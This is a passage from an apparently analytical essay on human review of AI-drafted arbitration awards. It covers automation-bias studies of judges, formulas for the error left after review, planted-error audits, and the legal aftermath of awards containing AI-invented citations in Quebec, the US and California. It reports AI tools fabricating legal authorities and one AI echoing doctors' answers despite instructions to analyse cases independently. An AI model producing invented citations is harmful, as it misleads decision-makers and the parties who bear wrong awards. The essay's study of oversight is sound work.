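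Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random choices. The tenth who did better than the algorithm had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges put too much weight on facts with little predictive value, such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a violent crime while on release.

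These results don't fit easily with the randomised trial, in which the recommendations were worse than the judges' decisions. The two studies evaluated different tools in different places, and a judge whose overrides improve on a poor tool's results may make a good tool's results worse. Counting how often reviewers override a system therefore doesn't show an institution whether the overrides are right. The example of the best bail judges suggests that an arbitrator has a stronger reason to depart from the draft when the system missed something specific, such as an exhibit, than when the result merely feels too generous.

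Judges also respond to the personal consequences of their decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 40%, or by 30–40% in another version of the paper. Albright argues that a visible mistake, such as releasing someone who is then arrested for a violent crime, harms a judge less when there is a recommendation because she can point to the algorithm's advice.

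Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did little for public safety.

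### Why a draft may be harder to resist than a score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance among judges. That is a fair reading for risk scores, although frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance, because a judge who rejects half of all recommendations may still accept wrong ones in the other half. Their review also excludes AI that writes documents, and there are several reasons to expect people to treat a drafted judgment differently from a risk score.

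A judge can weigh a score against her own view of the defendant, but an arbitrator who starts from a draft may not have formed a view yet. Disagreeing with a draft also takes more work. Virginia judges could ignore a recommendation for an alternative punishment without giving a reason, because the ordinary sentencing range remained open to them, but they had to write a justification if they went outside the sentencing guidelines. They followed the recommendation 44% of the time and stayed within the guidelines about 80% of the time. The duty to explain probably contributed to this gap, though it can't account for all of it because the two figures concern different choices. An arbitrator can approve a draft by signing it, but if she disagrees, she has to replace its reasoning, recalculate the sum and check that the rest still makes sense.

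Other kinds of suggestion do influence judges. In a 1975 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, bail judges said they weighed many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Experiments with written case descriptions have also found that judges' decisions move towards numbers they have just seen. So judges may have ignored risk scores because they distrusted this kind of advice, rather than because they habitually think for themselves. They might not distrust a well-written draft in familiar legal language as much.

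Time pressure probably makes an AI draft more influential. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, experts gave slightly more weight to their own first assessment than to the AI's recommendation, but the recommendation appeared to have more influence under time pressure. This evidence is indirect, because the participants were pathologists rather than arbitrators and had made their own assessment before they saw the AI's.

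Bail judges and arbitrators also face different consequences for their mistakes. A bail judge who releases the wrong person may face public anger, which can lead her to follow a recommendation or override it, whichever is easier to defend. An arbitrator's mistakes usually stay private and courts rarely correct them, so an arbitrator may feel less pressure to depart from a draft, particularly if the institution that appointed her also supplied the software.

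How easily a recommendation can be checked may matter most. A student with the Default Assistant could open a highlighted date and compare it with the requirement in seconds. A judge can't check whether a defendant will reoffend, so she has to trust the score or her own instinct. A draft award contains both kinds of claim. The arbitrator can quickly verify that Exhibit 3 is only a request for a price, but no passage would settle whether the builder's conduct amounted to consent. The good results from Los Angeles should therefore carry over better to dates, sums and quotations than to legal judgment.

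None of these studies gave a judge or an arbitrator a complete AI draft. An institution could test this by giving arbitrators the same file with and without a draft. Ben-Michael and colleagues made a similar comparison with risk scores, but across different cases. Without a record of who should have won, the institution would need to plant known errors in the drafts or pay a separate panel to decide each case, so that it could score the results.

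## How much error review removes, and how to arrange it

An institution could measure two rates for its reviewers by planting errors in AI drafts or by using cases that a panel had already decided. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct. The false-correction rate, f, is the share of correct drafts that they make wrong. If the institution also knows e, the share of drafts that are wrong before review, it can calculate how many decisions will be wrong after review.

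### The error left after review

Wrong decisions reach the parties in two ways. The reviewer misses some of the wrong drafts, which leaves an error rate of e(1 − d), and she spoils some of the right ones, which adds (1 − e)f. The error rate after review, R, is the sum:

R = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review the error rate would be e, so review lowers it only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, that is, if the reviewer corrects more drafts than she spoils. This is harder than it sounds, because most drafts are right and she has many more chances to spoil one than to correct one.

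The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative. Suppose that e is 8%, d is 50% and f is 2%. Out of 1,000 drafts, 80 are wrong and 920 are right. The reviewer corrects 40 of the wrong ones and spoils about 18 of the right ones, which leaves about 58 wrong decisions, so R is 5.84%. Even though f is only 2%, the errors she introduces offset nearly half of her corrections.

If automation bias cuts d to 20%, she corrects only 16 drafts and still spoils 18. R rises to 8.24%, which is worse than no review. With these values of e and f, she has to catch more than 23% of the wrong drafts for her review to reduce the error rate.

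The starting values are close to what the results of Worledge and colleagues imply for a single legal requirement, where the tool was wrong about 7% of the time and the students corrected a little over half of its mistakes but spoiled about 3% of its right answers. Review has had much worse results on other tasks. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, e was 25%, d was 38% and f was about 18%, which gives an R of 29%. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment on telling lies from truth, in which people advised by a model that was 90% accurate were themselves only 76% accurate. They must have rejected at least about 15% of the model's right answers, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. People are notoriously bad at spotting lies, so f should be lower where an exhibit can settle the point.

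The formula treats every decision as either right or wrong. If an arbitrator fixed the subtraction in the drywall draft but left the $5,500 in place, the award would still be wrong, so the formula would count her review as a miss.

### When the system gets better

Now suppose the system improves until only 2% of its drafts are wrong, while f stays at 2%. Out of 1,000 drafts, 20 are wrong, and the reviewer spoils about 20 of the other 980. Review then reduces the number of wrong decisions only if she catches more than 98% of the errors. If she still catches half, review raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to about 30, even though the same reviewer was useful when e was 8%. With her values of d and f, review stops helping once e falls below about 3.8%.

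In practice, d probably won't stay the same. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of human supervision, cites research showing that inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The errors that remain after an improvement may also be the hardest to see.

Face recognition provides a direct test of this. The software declares a match when two photographs score above a chosen similarity threshold, and a higher threshold produces fewer false matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces from the results of four commercial algorithms, without revealing the algorithms' conclusions. The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches from the lowest threshold and 21% of those from the highest. Strangers whose photographs score above the highest threshold also look very alike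 to people. Similarly, a legal drafting system that no longer makes arithmetic errors may leave its reviewers with mostly subtle misreadings to catch.

The volunteers also failed to recognise about a third of the true matches. With d at 79% and f at 33%, review would reduce total errors only if more than 29% of the declared matches were false. This threshold overstates the problem, because the researchers chose the least similar photographs of the same person and counted "not sure" as a rejection. Still, the share of false matches that volunteers missed varied almost twofold between algorithms of comparable accuracy. An institution choosing between two drafting tools would do well to test each with its own reviewers.

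Greater accuracy can create other problems. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites work by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. And if cheaper procedures triple the number of cases while the error rate halves, the number of wrong decisions rises by half.

An institution with a 2% error rate could keep its reviewers and try to lower f. Suppose it lets a reviewer change a finding only if she can name the exhibit or authority that contradicts it, and f falls to 0.2%. She then needs to catch only about 10% of the errors to do more good than harm. But the rule would also stop some sound corrections that rest on judgment.

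### Weighing errors by the harm they do

The calculations so far give every error the same weight, whether it is a £10 slip or an award that closes a business. In the improved system, with e and f at 2% and d at 50%, the reviewer corrects 10 drafts in 1,000 and introduces errors into about 20. If each error she corrects would have cost a party £5,000 and each one she introduces costs £500, she prevents £50,000 of harm and causes £9,800. Review is then worthwhile even though it leaves more decisions wrong. It would do more harm than good if she mostly corrected minor errors, such as wrong dates, and introduced serious ones, such as misjudging whether a contract existed.

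Review also takes time, which should be included in the same calculation. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, describes a test in which checking a whole draft took 27 minutes and an error that slipped through took up 10 hours. Checking everything therefore saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error, assuming that a full check catches every error. If it catches half, the threshold doubles to 9%.

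In arbitration, counting an escaped error as equivalent to 10 hours may greatly understate its harm, because the losing party usually can't get the merits reopened. An institution that counts only its own money will also review too little, because it pays for the reviewer's hours while the party bears the harm of a wrong award.

### Every draft, or only the flagged ones

People can save hours by reviewing only some of the drafts. The table compares the options over 1,000 cases, using the first set of illustrative values.

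| Arrangement | Cases a person examines | Wrong drafts put right | Right drafts made wrong | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Review of every draft | 1,000 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Review of a flagged 20% | 200 | 24 | 3 | 59 |
| Appeals only | At least 12 | About 10 | Not counted | 70 |

In the third row, the system or a set of rules flags 200 drafts, which contain 60% of the errors, or 48. The reviewer corrects half of them. The other 800 drafts go out unreviewed, including 32 that are wrong, but she cannot introduce errors into the 768 that are right. The result is almost as good as full review, with a fifth of the work. If she uses some of the time saved to read each flagged file properly and d rises to 70%, only 49 wrong decisions remain.

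How much error review removes depends on which cases the flag picks. If it picked cases at random, 76 wrong decisions would remain. A flag based on the system's confidence could easily have missed the café's case.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested flags based on confidence. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online answered questions on facts, specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. Software then chose between the human answer and the AI's based on how confident each was. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the combination on 69.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised the score to about 78%, because people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of all questions. The software couldn't find those questions because the model was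 about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

On questions where the model had low confidence, people answered 28.4% correctly, compared with the model's 37.7%. When they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, they reached 38.3%, mainly by adopting correct suggestions. These people were not experts. An experienced arbitrator might get more of the hard cases right, but would still see only flagged cases.

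An institution could flag drafts by features of the file, such as an exhibit the draft never mentions or a party who hasn't replied, instead of by the system's confidence. Either way, it needs evidence that the unflagged drafts are good enough to release. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets out rules for releasing AI answers or passing them to experts while controlling the error rate among those released. The method requires experts to evaluate AI outputs first, and the paper derives a minimum amount of evaluation needed. Selective review therefore requires initial expert work that the table doesn't include.

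### Deciding first and seeing the draft afterwards

In another arrangement, the arbitrator reads the record and writes down her findings and a provisional sum before opening the AI's draft. She then compares the two and explains any difference. This should protect her from anchoring, but it takes the most time because she has to decide all 1,000 cases herself. The draft still saves her some typing and serves as a second opinion.

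The evidence that human review works is mixed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements. The researchers scripted advice from a supposed AI system, which was right about two defendants and wrong about the third. When the advice was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

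The first group did better before seeing the advice, but they then saw it too and had to confirm or modify it. Their success rate fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, had a similar result. After confirming or modifying the advice, 31% of those who had first judged for themselves were right in all three cases where it was wrong, compared with 30% of those who had not.

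In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants also answered each question before consulting the model. By the researchers' statistical estimate, the probability that participants gave to the model's preferred answer rose from 53% to 81% after the conversation. Participants moved towards that answer even when it was wrong, though by less.

Doctors did better in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The AI on its own scored at least as well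 as either group. Its accuracy probably explains the contrast with Agudo's experiments, in which the advice was deliberately wrong a third of the time, because seeing good advice early does little damage. Doctors who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case and the others took 631, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis.

The doctors' answers also seemed to influence the AI in the trial. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently, but when doctors answered first, it received their answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A dispute platform should therefore produce its draft without access to the arbitrator's notes. For the same reason, an analysis that the AI Arbitrator regenerates after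 the arbitrator's feedback is weak evidence that her feedback was right.

Agudo and colleagues suggest having another person review cases where the first reviewer and the AI disagree. That would address the weakness in their results, because the first reviewer's initial answer would be on record and she couldn't change it unnoticed. It would add little cost if disagreements were rare.

### Appeals and random audits

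An appeal system lets the parties choose which cases a person decides afresh. If 15% of the 80 wronged parties appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, about 10 wrong decisions are corrected and 70 stand. This takes little reviewer time, but parties with no good argument will also appeal. If 5% of the losing parties in the other 920 cases appeal, someone has to read 46 more files.

Neither of those success figures comes from an experiment, and the first may be too high. If wronged parties appealed at the 6% rate at which Los Angeles debt defendants respond to claims, 76 wrong decisions would stand, mostly against people who lacked the time or confidence to object. A right of appeal is a weak safeguard for full automation where few people use it.

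Appeals work better as an addition to review. If the institution reviews the flagged fifth of drafts and also allows appeals on the same terms, the number of wrong decisions falls from 59 to about 52. Reviewing every draft and allowing appeals would leave 51. In arbitration, the parties would have to agree to the appeal stage.

Random audits catch few errors directly. The institution selects cases at random, including ones that nobody flagged or appealed, and has a person decide each from the record without seeing the draft. If 5.84% of decisions are wrong, an audit of 50 will find about three errors. That is a rate of 6%, but the 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 2% to 16%. An audit this small can reveal little beyond a disastrously high error rate.

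Random audits can catch errors in cases that look normal. The audit by Worledge and colleagues found defects this way. Auditors can be wrong too, so an institution needs a second reading wherever the audit and the decision differ. It should also take its sample before the arbitrator signs, because discovering a misread contract a month after the award may help future parties but comes too late for the parties in that case.

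A simulation of payments in the US food assistance programme suggests that it helps to check unflagged cases as well as flagged ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares reviewing only the cases an AI flags with reviewing those and also doing ordinary checks on unflagged cases. The main version assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flagged cases. With the AI's figure lowered to 60%, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it with both kinds of check. Ordinary review can also find types of error that the AI would miss even if it flagged every error it could detect.

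In the combined arrangement, flagged cases got no further check, so a botched correction stayed in place. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the flagged errors, 24 jurisdictions met the target. These results follow from the assumptions and don't show how real caseworkers would behave, but they are a reason to include some already reviewed cases in an audit.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss half of the wrong drafts and their misses are unrelated, together they miss a quarter, or 20 of the 80. But each also spoils some correct drafts. If either can change the text and neither undoes the other's mistakes, the number of spoiled drafts doubles from about 18 to 36. The total is then about 56 wrong decisions, two fewer than with one reviewer, at twice the price.

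The two reviewers will probably tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that half of the errors are easy, such as wrong sums, and each reviewer finds 90% of them. The other half are hard, such as a defence that the draft never mentions, and each reviewer finds 10%. Each reviewer still finds 50% of all errors, but together they miss 33 wrong drafts instead of 20, because the second mostly finds errors that the first has already found. Adding the 36 spoiled drafts gives 69 wrong decisions, more than one reviewer would have left.

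Giving two reviewers different tasks would help more than having both sign off on the same draft. One could list the claims and defences from the parties' statements without opening the draft, while the other traces the draft's findings to the exhibits. If they disagree about a change, a third person could decide, which would keep f low.

An AI checker costs less than a second arbitrator, but Xu and colleagues warn that such checkers may miss the same errors as the systems they monitor. They can do well on narrower tasks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI drafts containing planted defects. It caught 32% of the defects when it could look up one item, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. The test used only 25 defective drafts for each number of lookups. Every defect was also of a kind that a lookup could expose, so the results are weak evidence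 of whether a checker would notice a defence missing from the draft.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

The same method works on human reviewers. The institution takes files for which it knows the right answer, puts one realistic error into each draft, mixes these drafts with sound ones and gives them all to reviewers as ordinary work. It then counts how many of the errors the reviewers correct. If they correct 45 out of 60, the estimate of d is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%.

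An overall correction rate can hide a much lower rate for one type of error. Suppose the 60 planted errors include 15 of each of four types, and reviewers correct all 15 wrong sums, 14 false citations, 11 misread exhibits and 5 missing defences. The overall rate is 75%, but the rate for missing defences is only 33%, with an interval from about 15% to 58%. If the system's real mistakes are mostly omissions, 75% is far too high an estimate of the share reviewers will correct. It is therefore best to plant errors that the system has actually made, as Edakoth and colleagues did by using the algorithms' own false matches.

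The sound drafts in the mix are for measuring f, and more of them are needed because f is small. If reviewers spoil 4 out of 200, the estimate of f is 2%, with an interval from about 0.8% to 5%. With e at 8%, putting the ends of both intervals into the formula gives an R between 2% and 7.6%. The institution could be fairly confident that review helps, but it would not know by how much.

Test files have to look ordinary, because reviewers will search harder if they can recognize them. Errors also have to be about as rare as in real work, or reviewers will become more alert than usual. This makes the test slow, since planting 60 errors at a rate of 8% of drafts requires 750 files. Adding a few test files every week and combining the results over a year may work well. If only a handful of reviewers supply all the answers, the interval will be wider than the simple calculation gives, because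 one careless person can account for many of the misses.

Test files should come from closed or invented cases. If the institution plants an error in a live dispute and the reviewer misses it, someone has to intercept the award before it reaches the parties.

### What an override rate can't show

Institutions can count overrides without any of this trouble, but the count is nearly useless by itself. Here are three illustrative reviewers who each override 58 drafts in 1,000, of which 80 were wrong:

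| Reviewer | Wrong drafts put right | Right drafts made wrong | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | 2 | 26 |
| Second | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Third | 8 | 50 | 122 |

An institution could not tell them apart by the number of overrides alone. A fall in the override rate would not show whether the drafts had improved or the reviewers had stopped reading.

Officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time, according to research that Agudo and colleagues cite. Only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. These figures suggest that officials may be rubber-stamping the ratings, but a high-risk label can be useful even if most people who receive it don't reoffend, as long as people with lower ratings reoffend less often. To judge the officials, we would need to know what happened in the cases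 where they disagreed, and in a sample of cases where they should have disagreed but didn't.

A high override rate also doesn't show that reviewers reach the right answer. In Agudo's first experiment, 125 of the 150 participants (83%) rejected the wrong advice about the third defendant, but only 58 of them reached the right answer. The other 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, although the testimony pointed clearly one way. Similarly, an arbitrator who distrusts an AI's draft award of $31,500 and lowers it only part of the way to the correct amount has overridden the AI, but the builder still pays too much.

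## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the arbitrator in the drywall dispute signs the draft with all four errors in it, so the builder has to pay at least $7,500 too much. "Who is responsible?" can then mean who made the decision, who must explain it, who can correct it or who bears the loss, and these are often different people.

### Four questions about one wrong award

Legally, the decision is the arbitrator's because she signed the award. This is true even though the software proposed the result, the AAA built and configured the software, and both parties agreed to let it make a preliminary decision.

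She must also explain the decision, and the parties normally get no explanation beyond the reasons in the award. Those reasons can show why the builder lost, but not why the system treated a request for a price as an approval. The supplier of the underlying language model probably couldn't explain that either, and it has no duty to the parties to try.

The arbitrator can correct anything in the award before signing it, but afterwards she can fix only clerical and arithmetic errors. A court can cancel the award on narrow grounds but cannot rewrite it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) can fix its software, but that helps only later users.

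The loss stays with the builder, mainly because arbitrators and institutions are commonly immune from lawsuits. Under England's Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitrator isn't liable for anything she does in that role unless she acts in bad faith. US courts generally protect arbitrators much as they protect judges, and extend the protection to the institutions that administer cases. Under the AAA's ordinary commercial rules, the parties also agree not to hold the AAA or the arbitrator liable. The usual justification for immunity is that an arbitrator would not decide freely if every losing party could sue her.

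That justification fits an institution better when it only appoints arbitrators and handles the paperwork than when it also supplies the draft. The English Act protects an institution when it appoints an arbitrator, and doesn't make it liable for the arbitrator's mistakes merely because it appointed her. It is unclear whether a court would extend this protection to faulty drafting software. The institution looks safer in the United States, because a court there could treat the drafting tool as part of administering the case.

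An outside software supplier usually has a contract with the institution, not with the builder, and such contracts tend to cap the supplier's liability. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data. A wrong award causes a purely financial loss, so the directive would not cover it.

### The Quebec award

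The fullest court ruling on an arbitrator's use of AI is the Quebec Superior Court's decision of 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, it appears to be the first decision by a state court to set aside an AI-drafted award.

Centre de Santé Osman, a care provider, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. Under their agreement, a provider had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. Osman's association, ARIHQ, sent one on 1 August 2024.

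The parties chose their arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten. He heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award in early November, just within the three months Quebec law allows.

They first argued that the 90-day limit was illegal, since Quebec law gives people three years to sue and forbids contracts to change that period. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this because a court asked to annul an award can't review the arbitrator's view of the law, even if it is wrong. In any case, Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a similar clause, which required a contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days. Jeanniot's result was therefore quite possibly right.

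The second argument succeeded. Jeanniot had cited an article and three court decisions that nobody could find. The reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases. He also cited an arbitration award to show that a 30-day limit in a contract could be valid. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that no such award existed, and a real decision with a similar number concerned a time limit set by statute. These five sources were the only ones he cited for his own legal reasoning. The genuine citations were all in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

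Quebec's code of civil procedure lets a court annul an award when the agreed procedure wasn't followed, though it doesn't list the use of AI as a ground. The Quebec Superior Court gave several reasons for treating delegation to AI as a failure to follow that procedure. The parties had chosen this arbitrator for his experience and integrity, so they could expect him to decide. He had a duty to keep his deliberations confidential, which exists so that the award reflects only his opinion. He also had to write the reasons himself, because a decision-maker often learns that a first impression was wrong only when trying to justify it.

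The last reason matters most for AI drafting. If an arbitrator tests her view by writing out her reasons, a tool that writes them for her removes that check. She may sign a good draft without discovering that she couldn't have justified part of it herself.

Santé Québec, which was defending the award, objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. Justice Sheehan replied that a civil court need only find a fact more likely than not, and that the false references were in evidence. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

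That inference is uncertain because the judgment doesn't identify the tool or describe how Jeanniot used it. He could have made up his mind at the hearing and then asked a chatbot for authorities that supported him. That would be a serious failure to check his sources, but he would still have made the decision himself. The judge partly addressed this uncertainty by asking whether the breach probably affected the outcome. He wrote that a party could reasonably think checking the cases would have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

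### What the court allowed, and who paid

Under the ruling, decision-makers may still use research assistants, clerks and translators, consult colleagues and draw on the parties' notes, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting. The judge saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, and listed summarising, searching, transcribing and polishing existing text among the common uses.

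He also said that, before annulling an award with a wrong reference, a court should weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the procedure and how far it affected the award. Minimal use of AI, or a false citation on a minor issue, might not justify annulment. On an ordinary appeal, where a court can look at the merits, the court might uphold a correct decision even after a serious breach.

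Lawyers have read the case differently. Blake's *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Law360 Canada, 2026) says the award was annulled because AI had helped to write the reasons. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* points out that the issue was not whether using AI is itself a ground for annulment. The second reading is closer to the judgment, whose list of exceptions would make little sense if any AI drafting were enough to annul an award.

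The ruling may also influence courts outside Quebec. Wolters Kluwer explains that the Quebec ground closely resembles one in the New York Convention and one in the Model Law, a United Nations template that many countries have used for their arbitration statutes. Courts applying those texts mostly look for a serious defect or a link between the defect and the outcome, as the Quebec court did.

The court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who may well dismiss the claim again, this time citing genuine authorities. It also awarded costs, which the losing side normally pays. The losing side in court was Santé Québec, which had won the arbitration and had not fabricated any authorities. Because the arbitrator decided badly, the parties had to pay for a second set of lawyers and wait longer for a decision.

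### A US challenge that never reached the AI question

John LaPaglia, who bought games on the online store Steam, claimed that its owner, Valve, had inflated prices by breaking competition law. The AAA administered the arbitration separately from its AI Arbitrator service. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other people and ruled for Valve on 7 January 2025.

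LaPaglia asked a federal court to cancel the award. His *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* gave three grounds, including that the arbitrator, Saydah, had outsourced his role to AI. His evidence was circumstantial. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the 29-page award came 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays. According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025), LaPaglia also alleged that Saydah had told the parties that he used AI to write articles and that he wanted to decide quickly because he had a trip to the Galapagos Islands booked.

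The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, noted that LaPaglia's own petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that doesn't contain it. The words seem to come from an editor's note printed with the case.

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI. Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed LaPaglia's petition to cancel the award on 9 December for lack of jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act sets out when a court may cancel an award, but doesn't by itself give federal courts the power to hear the request. The petition must show another basis for jurisdiction, such as a dispute between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages and received nothing, and he gave no figure for the legal fees that he said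 would bring the total above $75,000.

A state court was the other possible venue, but Valve had already gone to one. Valve says a court in Washington State confirmed the award in June 2025. The US Supreme Court has since eased the jurisdictional problem for some parties. Cleary Gottlieb's *US Supreme Court rules that federal courts retain jurisdiction* reports that a federal court keeps its power over a lawsuit that it paused to let the parties arbitrate. The ruling is little help to a consumer who, like LaPaglia, begins with a demand for arbitration rather than a lawsuit.

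Even with jurisdiction, he would have faced a high bar. The Act allows a court to cancel an award for four kinds of reason:

- someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means;
- an arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt;
- the arbitrators misbehaved in a way that harmed a party's rights, for example by refusing to hear important evidence;
- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no final and definite award.

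LaPaglia relied on the last two grounds. Delegating the decision fits best under exceeded powers, since a contract that gives one person the power to decide doesn't obviously let that person give it to someone else. But the US District Court for the Southern District of California described judicial review as "both limited and highly deferential", and it places the burden of proof on the party challenging the award.

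### Proving over-reliance without a false citation

The Quebec parties could prove their case with a legal database, but someone who suspects that an arbitrator relied too heavily on AI has much less evidence when the award's citations are sound.

Writing an award quickly is weak evidence that an arbitrator used AI, because an experienced arbitrator can write 29 pages in two weeks. Style is even weaker evidence, because legal prose was formulaic long before language models, and software that claims to detect AI writing both flags human writing and misses AI writing. An arbitrator's remark about using AI for articles is not reliable evidence of how she wrote an award.

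It may be impossible to tell whether a person or the software made the errors that matter most. A tired human could have misread the builder's email just as the software did, and a court that can't review the merits would not consider who misread it. Parties to an AI Arbitrator case also have neither the draft nor the arbitrator's testimony as evidence. The secrecy of deliberations, which counted against delegation in Quebec, would make delegation harder to investigate.

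The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) refers to one researcher's count of 1,641 legal decisions involving material invented by AI, mostly false citations. Such a list leaves out cases in which AI made less obvious errors. If drafting tools stop inventing citations, the list will stop growing, and people might conclude that reviewers have become more careful.

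The Quebec ruling therefore exposes only the least careful arbitrators to annulment. An arbitrator who checks every citation and nothing else has protected her award from annulment, but not from most kinds of error. To prove that she neglected the rest, a party would need records of the review itself.

### California's new rule

California has chosen to regulate the arbitrator's conduct directly through Senate Bill 574. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, after both houses passed it with no votes against, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

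The part on arbitrators bars them from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool, meaning one that produces content such as text or images. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they tell the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, let the parties comment. Their existing duties of neutrality, competence and diligence still apply.

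Suppose in the drywall case the system supplies a typical price for a partition from its general knowledge. Neither party submitted that figure, so the arbitrator has to disclose it before relying on it. If the system only summarises the builder's emails, this clause doesn't apply, and she needn't tell anyone that she used AI.

An earlier draft of the bill, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July, barred arbitrators from using AI to replace their independent analysis, from giving it any task that could influence a decision, and from assuming that sources exist if the tool can't cite them verifiably. It also made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award, whatever tools they had used. The bill no longer contains any of these provisions. It also no longer requires judges to disclose AI use in their rulings, and instead requires the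 state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard for judges.

The committee thought that the specific clauses about arbitrators mostly used synonyms for "delegate", but the clauses on responsibility and unverifiable sources do not. The enacted law is now stricter with lawyers than with arbitrators about verifying AI output. A lawyer must take reasonable steps to verify it and may not file a citation that no responsible attorney has personally checked. An arbitrator has no express duty to verify anything, though signing an award full of invented cases would surely breach her duty of diligence.

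The section on arbitrators also contains no penalty for a breach and no provision making the resulting award void. A losing party would still have the problem of proving the breach, and would then have to fit it into California's existing grounds for cancelling awards, which include arbitrators exceeding their powers and misconduct that causes substantial prejudice.

Federal law may also limit the rule, because it overrides state laws that interfere with agreements to arbitrate. In its January analysis, *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee expected no conflict, since the bill only guides how arbitrators use AI. That seems right when an arbitrator quietly consults a chatbot, but it is less certain when two companies have expressly agreed to an AI-drafted award and one later invokes the state law to escape it.

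### Is a reviewed draft a delegated decision?

On the strict reading, the AAA's AI Arbitrator does part of the deciding when it analyses the issues and proposes a winner, so a later human review can't cure the delegation. Puri, a mediator and former San Francisco judge, took this view of an earlier draft of the bill in *AI in ADR*, writing that California cases could not use the AI Arbitrator if the bill passed unchanged. The bill still contains the words she relied on, "any part". The reasoning in Quebec about the value of writing one's own reasons also supports the strict view.

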